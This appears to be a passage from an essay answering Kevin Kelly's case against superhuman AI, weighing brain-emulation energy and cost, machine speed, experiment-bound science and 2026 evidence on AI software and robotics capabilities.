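The philosopher Paul Thagard built an argument on this kind of difference in a 2022 paper, *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*. Real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material that does the processing. Thagard concludes that thinking depends on its substrate, and that this weakens the case for transferring minds into computers. His argument resembles Kelly's, with energy in place of time, and it has the same gap, because a process that uses more energy on silicon needn't be a different kind of thinking. Energy could rule out a silicon mind in practice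 only if the mind needed more than anyone could supply.

The power needed to emulate a brain depends mostly on the level of detail. At LineShine's benchmark efficiency, about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each watt, the spiking-level estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 19 megawatts. The compartment level would take about 190 gigawatts, the output of nearly 200 large power stations, while Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ would take only 19 kilowatts. These figures are too low for current software, because real brain simulations use hardware much less efficiently than the benchmark does. But chips that compute only when a neuron fires could reduce the work by orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point, a silicon system designed this way, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

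The brain's low power use also limits how much computing it can do. Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Thagard argued in 2002 that individual proteins might act as computing elements, and Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate of the brain's computation as 10²³ operations per second. If each operation erased even one bit, the brain would need about 300 watts. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but it suggests that the brain's efficiency comes partly from doing less computation than the highest estimates assume.

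### Making a human in nine months

Kelly predicted that "wetware", a brain grown from living neurons, would think more like a person than silicon does. He expected it to cost more than having a child, since "making a human is something we can do in nine months."

Computers made with living neurons are still far too primitive to test either claim. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had improved at a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. In 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains living human neurons. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the dish, and getting better at *Pong* is no evidence that the tissue thinks like a person.

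Kelly is probably right that pregnancy is the cheaper way to get a single human brain. But a newborn can't do an adult's work, so the price of an adult mind has to include about two decades of food, housing, care and schooling. A brain grown in a laboratory would presumably need an upbringing too, but a software emulation of an adult would start with that adult's education.

The first such emulation would be very expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping one neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Automation may reduce the cost a great deal, as one AI system has reportedly sped up the checking of maps 84-fold. Still, Kelly is clearly right that having a child is a cheaper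 way to make a single mind.

The cost comparison favours the child much less if people want many minds. Every new person needs another nine months and another upbringing, but a finished emulation is a file that can be copied. Copying the 10,000 terabytes of a compartment-level model would take about 14 hours over a connection as fast as that of one LineShine node. The $8.6 trillion comes to $860,000 each when spread over ten million copies. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense".

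Each copy would still need its own hardware and power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 19 megawatts for a spiking-level emulation would cost $1,900 an hour, more than almost any human worker costs. If 10¹⁵ operations per second turned out to be enough, the electricity would cost about $1.90 an hour.

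## Whether superhuman AI needs to emulate human thought

Kelly's argument about the cost of emulation applies only to machines meant to copy a person. A company that wants a machine to write software or design drugs can use whatever method works on its hardware. AI could therefore outperform people even if Kelly is entirely right about how hard it is to emulate brain tissue in silicon.

### Results instead of resemblance

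The blogger Kaura made this reply in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. It answers both Kelly and Erik Hoel's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, which first appeared in July 2017, so Kaura's post came out at least two months after Kelly's essay.

Kaura grants that people may do human reasoning, in some detailed sense, more efficiently than a silicon computer ever could. Emulating a literal brain, with all its noise and redundancy, would probably be inefficient too. But to be dangerous, an AI only "needs to get stuff done". It has to draw conclusions from information about the physical world, recognise goals and plan, and Kaura sees no theoretical or practical reason why a silicon machine built for these tasks would do them inefficiently. This doesn't show that such a machine would do them well, but it shifts the burden of proof to Kelly, who has to say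 which useful tasks require a human way of thinking.

Kelly's premise 6 is that silicon minds will be unlike ours. To conclude that this limits what AI can do, he would also have to assume that only human-like thinking can do human work at a human level or above. He plainly doesn't believe this, since he calls the pocket calculator "a genius in math".

Kelly's essay in The Technium includes a list, adapted from his book *The Inevitable*, of minds we might consider superior to ours. It begins with "A mind like a human mind, just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine. But his argument about substrates seems to rule out building it. If human-like thought needs human-like tissue, it will run at roughly the speed of human tissue, because nobody can speed up neurons the way engineers speed up chips. Another entry is a mind that becomes immortal "by migrating from platform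 to platform", which would need the independence from its material that Kelly denied a few paragraphs earlier. He could answer that these minds need only be roughly like ours, but then premise 6 would allow a fast, roughly human mind in silicon.

If the material shapes the mind as strongly as Kelly thinks, human minds are also limited by neurons. Kaura lists several of these limits. Neurons in the cortex are already close to being so small that ion channels opening at random would make them misfire. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a larger brain would take longer to coordinate its parts. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Data centres have their own limits, such as heat and the delays between chips, but there is no reason to expect those limits to fall at the human level.

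Kelly also denies that any single machine will do everything better than people. He bases this on his claims about dimensions and trade-offs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has replied to the claim about dimensions. Hoel, a neuroscientist, supports the trade-off claim by drawing on the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. The theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are, so Hoel doesn't rely on them directly and instead proposes a looser principle, that specialists will outcompete generalists. Kaura replies that brains use much of their capacity for biological and social demands that a machine could trade away.

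Hoel's principle has done badly in robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares systems for controlling robots and ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for the job.

### What finite time implies

Kelly wrote that real time is often a matter of life or death. If so, a machine that reaches good decisions sooner than a person has an advantage, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an extreme version of such a machine a speed superintelligence. Kaura describes it as running several orders of magnitude faster than the cleverest people, with methods that need not be much better than theirs. Kaura adds that even if an AI had to think like a human, faster hardware could well make up for the inefficiency.

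For an emulation, this depends on whether the hardware's speed advantage is larger than the overhead. For a machine that uses its own method, the speed compared with a brain is:

**(machine's steps per second ÷ brain's steps per second) × (steps the brain needs ÷ steps the machine needs)**

In a step-by-step emulation, the second factor can't exceed 1, because the machine needs at least one step for each step it copies. A different method doesn't have this limit. The machine in the earlier example had a millionfold speed advantage but needed a billion steps to copy each of the original's, so it ran 1,000 times slower than the original. If it used a method that takes a tenth as many steps as the brain's, it would work ten million times faster than the brain.

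Estimates of machine speed often leave out the second factor, the number of steps that thinking takes. *Think Twice* (2013), an earlier reply to Kelly, compares a neuron that fires 200 times a second with a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. It concludes that a mind could run ten million times faster than ours and experience all the time since the founding of Rome in about two hours. But the human-scale brain simulations described earlier use chips of about that speed or faster and still run slower than a brain, so comparing speeds means little without also estimating the number of steps.

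Another argument from limited time is that improving intelligence may be computationally hard. The writer Ramez Naam used it against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, and Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers him. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also holds computing power fixed, although a capable AI could acquire more.

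Complexity theory describes how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size. By design, it leaves out constant factors such as hardware speed, which can matter a great deal in practice. If the computation grows with the square of the size, a machine with 100 times as much computing power can handle problems ten times as large. If it doubles with every added element, the same machine can handle only about six more elements, and Naam's case is much stronger.

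Gwern replies that people rarely need an exact solution to the worst case of such problems. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 programmers had a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the optimum. Small advantages can also have large effects. Neither the top chess program of 2016 nor Magnus Carlsen could search the whole game, but Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the program would have scored about 94% against Carlsen at his peak, enough to win 99.8% of five-game matches.

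In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about computational hardness according to which a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Gwern uses 3-SAT as an example of a problem that quickly becomes impossible as it grows, but also says that such expectations may rest on conjectures that could fail. The refutation removes some support for arguments like Naam's. It doesn't damage Gwern's reply, because Gwern accepts hardness for the sake of argument and denies that it would hold AI back. It is unclear how much easier the refutation makes 3-SAT in practice, since a method that is faster on enormous formulas may be slower on the ones people need to solve. Whether P equals NP also remains open.

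Gwern's most useful point against Kelly is that people also lack unlimited time and memory. An ant might eventually understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, but real ants have neither. Kelly argues that silicon won't match people at human thought because resources are finite. By the same reasoning, people may be unable to work through a large machine's thinking within a lifetime.

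### Delay and total output

Kelly's remarks about real time concern how long a machine takes to finish one task, but for many purposes total output matters more. Suppose a human lawyer reviews a contract in one hour and an emulated lawyer, running at a tenth of that speed, takes ten hours. If 1,000 copies of the emulated lawyer review ten contracts each, they finish 10,000 contracts in 100 hours, the same time 100 human lawyers would need.

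The copies do much worse if each step depends on the one before. A chain of 50 legal deductions that takes a person 50 hours takes a copy 500 hours, and the other 999 copies can't help.

Most large projects contain both kinds of work. Take one that would occupy a single person for 100 hours, of which ten hours must be done in sequence and the other 90 divide freely:

| Workers | Sequential part | Divisible part | Total |
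|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 10 hours | 90 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 people | 10 hours | 0.9 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 1,000 copies at a tenth of human speed | 100 hours | 0.9 hours | 100.9 hours |

Together, the copies take about as long as one person, even though they equal 100 people on the divisible part of the work. So even slow silicon minds could be worth having for work that divides well, but they would be useless for driving a car. Premise 4, that different platforms won't match in real time, does not limit how many machines can work at once.

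### Thinkism

Kelly's best argument against fast progress is that science needs experiments, which take time, and this has nothing to do with emulation. *Think Twice* reports that he published his critique of "thinkism" in late 2008, and the 2017 essay in The Technium repeats much of it. He argues that no amount of reading and contemplation will reveal how a cell ages. Biologists have to run experiments, and these take "calendar time" because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science significantly, but not that the results will be instant.

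If a project needs T years of thinking and E years of waiting for experiments, a speed superintelligence that thinks s times faster will finish it in T/s + E years. With two years of thinking and eight of waiting, a thousandfold increase in speed would only shorten the project from ten years to slightly more than eight.

*Think Twice* argues that intelligence can reduce E as well as T, because a better scientist can run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and can choose more informative ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

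Some discoveries seem to have been delayed more by a lack of thought than by a lack of data. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, according to *Think Twice*, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for more than 2,000 years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells. These cases show that T can be the larger part, but they are easy to pick in hindsight, and it is much harder to know how many discoveries are being delayed in the same way now.

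Kelly's argument is stronger for experiments that are inherently slow. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, a thousand parallel trials will still take five years. Choosing the right drug at the start would save years of failed trials, but the successful trial would still take five years. *Think Twice* accepts that real experiments will have to verify a superintelligence's models, so its suggestion that such a mind might work on a timescale of microseconds instead of months goes too far for medicine. The suggestion is much more reasonable for mathematics, where E is close to zero and results such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis need no laboratory.

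### What machines could do by late 2026

Neither Kelly nor his early critics could test their claims on a general AI system. The leading systems are now language models, none of which emulates a brain. If superhuman performance required emulation, these models should fall well short of skilled people at demanding work.

AI models don't need to emulate human thought to do many software tasks well. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people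 METR tested on coding and optimisation.

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model works or how fast it thinks. It is still relevant to Kelly's 2017 statement that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, by which he meant a doubling in power at regular intervals. Time horizons have grown that way, although they cover only some of the abilities Kelly had in mind.

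Jarred Sumner's account of rewriting Bun, a software project, gives an idea of total output. In July 2026, he described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Much of this work can be split into parts, and a translated program is quick to test, so E is small too.

Models do worse where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, this mix of strengths and weaknesses fits Kelly's prediction that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but not in all. Substrate doesn't explain the mix, because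 the same model writes excellent code and designs poor evaluations on the same silicon.

AI research is a good test of thinkism, because Kelly named intelligence itself as a problem that thinking alone can't solve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the central estimate as about twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably explains most of the increase, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

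A doubling is far less than the instant explosion Kelly argued against, and these systems contribute partly by running experiments, as he said they would have to. But AI experiments run in data centres, where more hardware can speed them up. Kelly's examples of cells and colliders are therefore a poor guide to how long waiting for experiments will slow AI research.

Robots provide a harder test of speed. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn physical tasks without a human body or an emulated brain. The success rate is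 weaker evidence that it can perform them in real time, because a simulator can pause while a model computes.

A physical robot has to act while its surroundings keep changing. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) describes tests with a real two-armed robot in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. But Toropov's team had to adjust for the model's delay, and each attempt cost about $5. Playground likewise describes robots as still slow, although they are improving quickly. On five established benchmarks, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Kelly's point about real time applies to these machines, which may choose the right movement too late to catch a falling cup. However, the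 delay comes from running a very large model, and engineers can reduce it with faster chips or smaller models without making either more like a brain.
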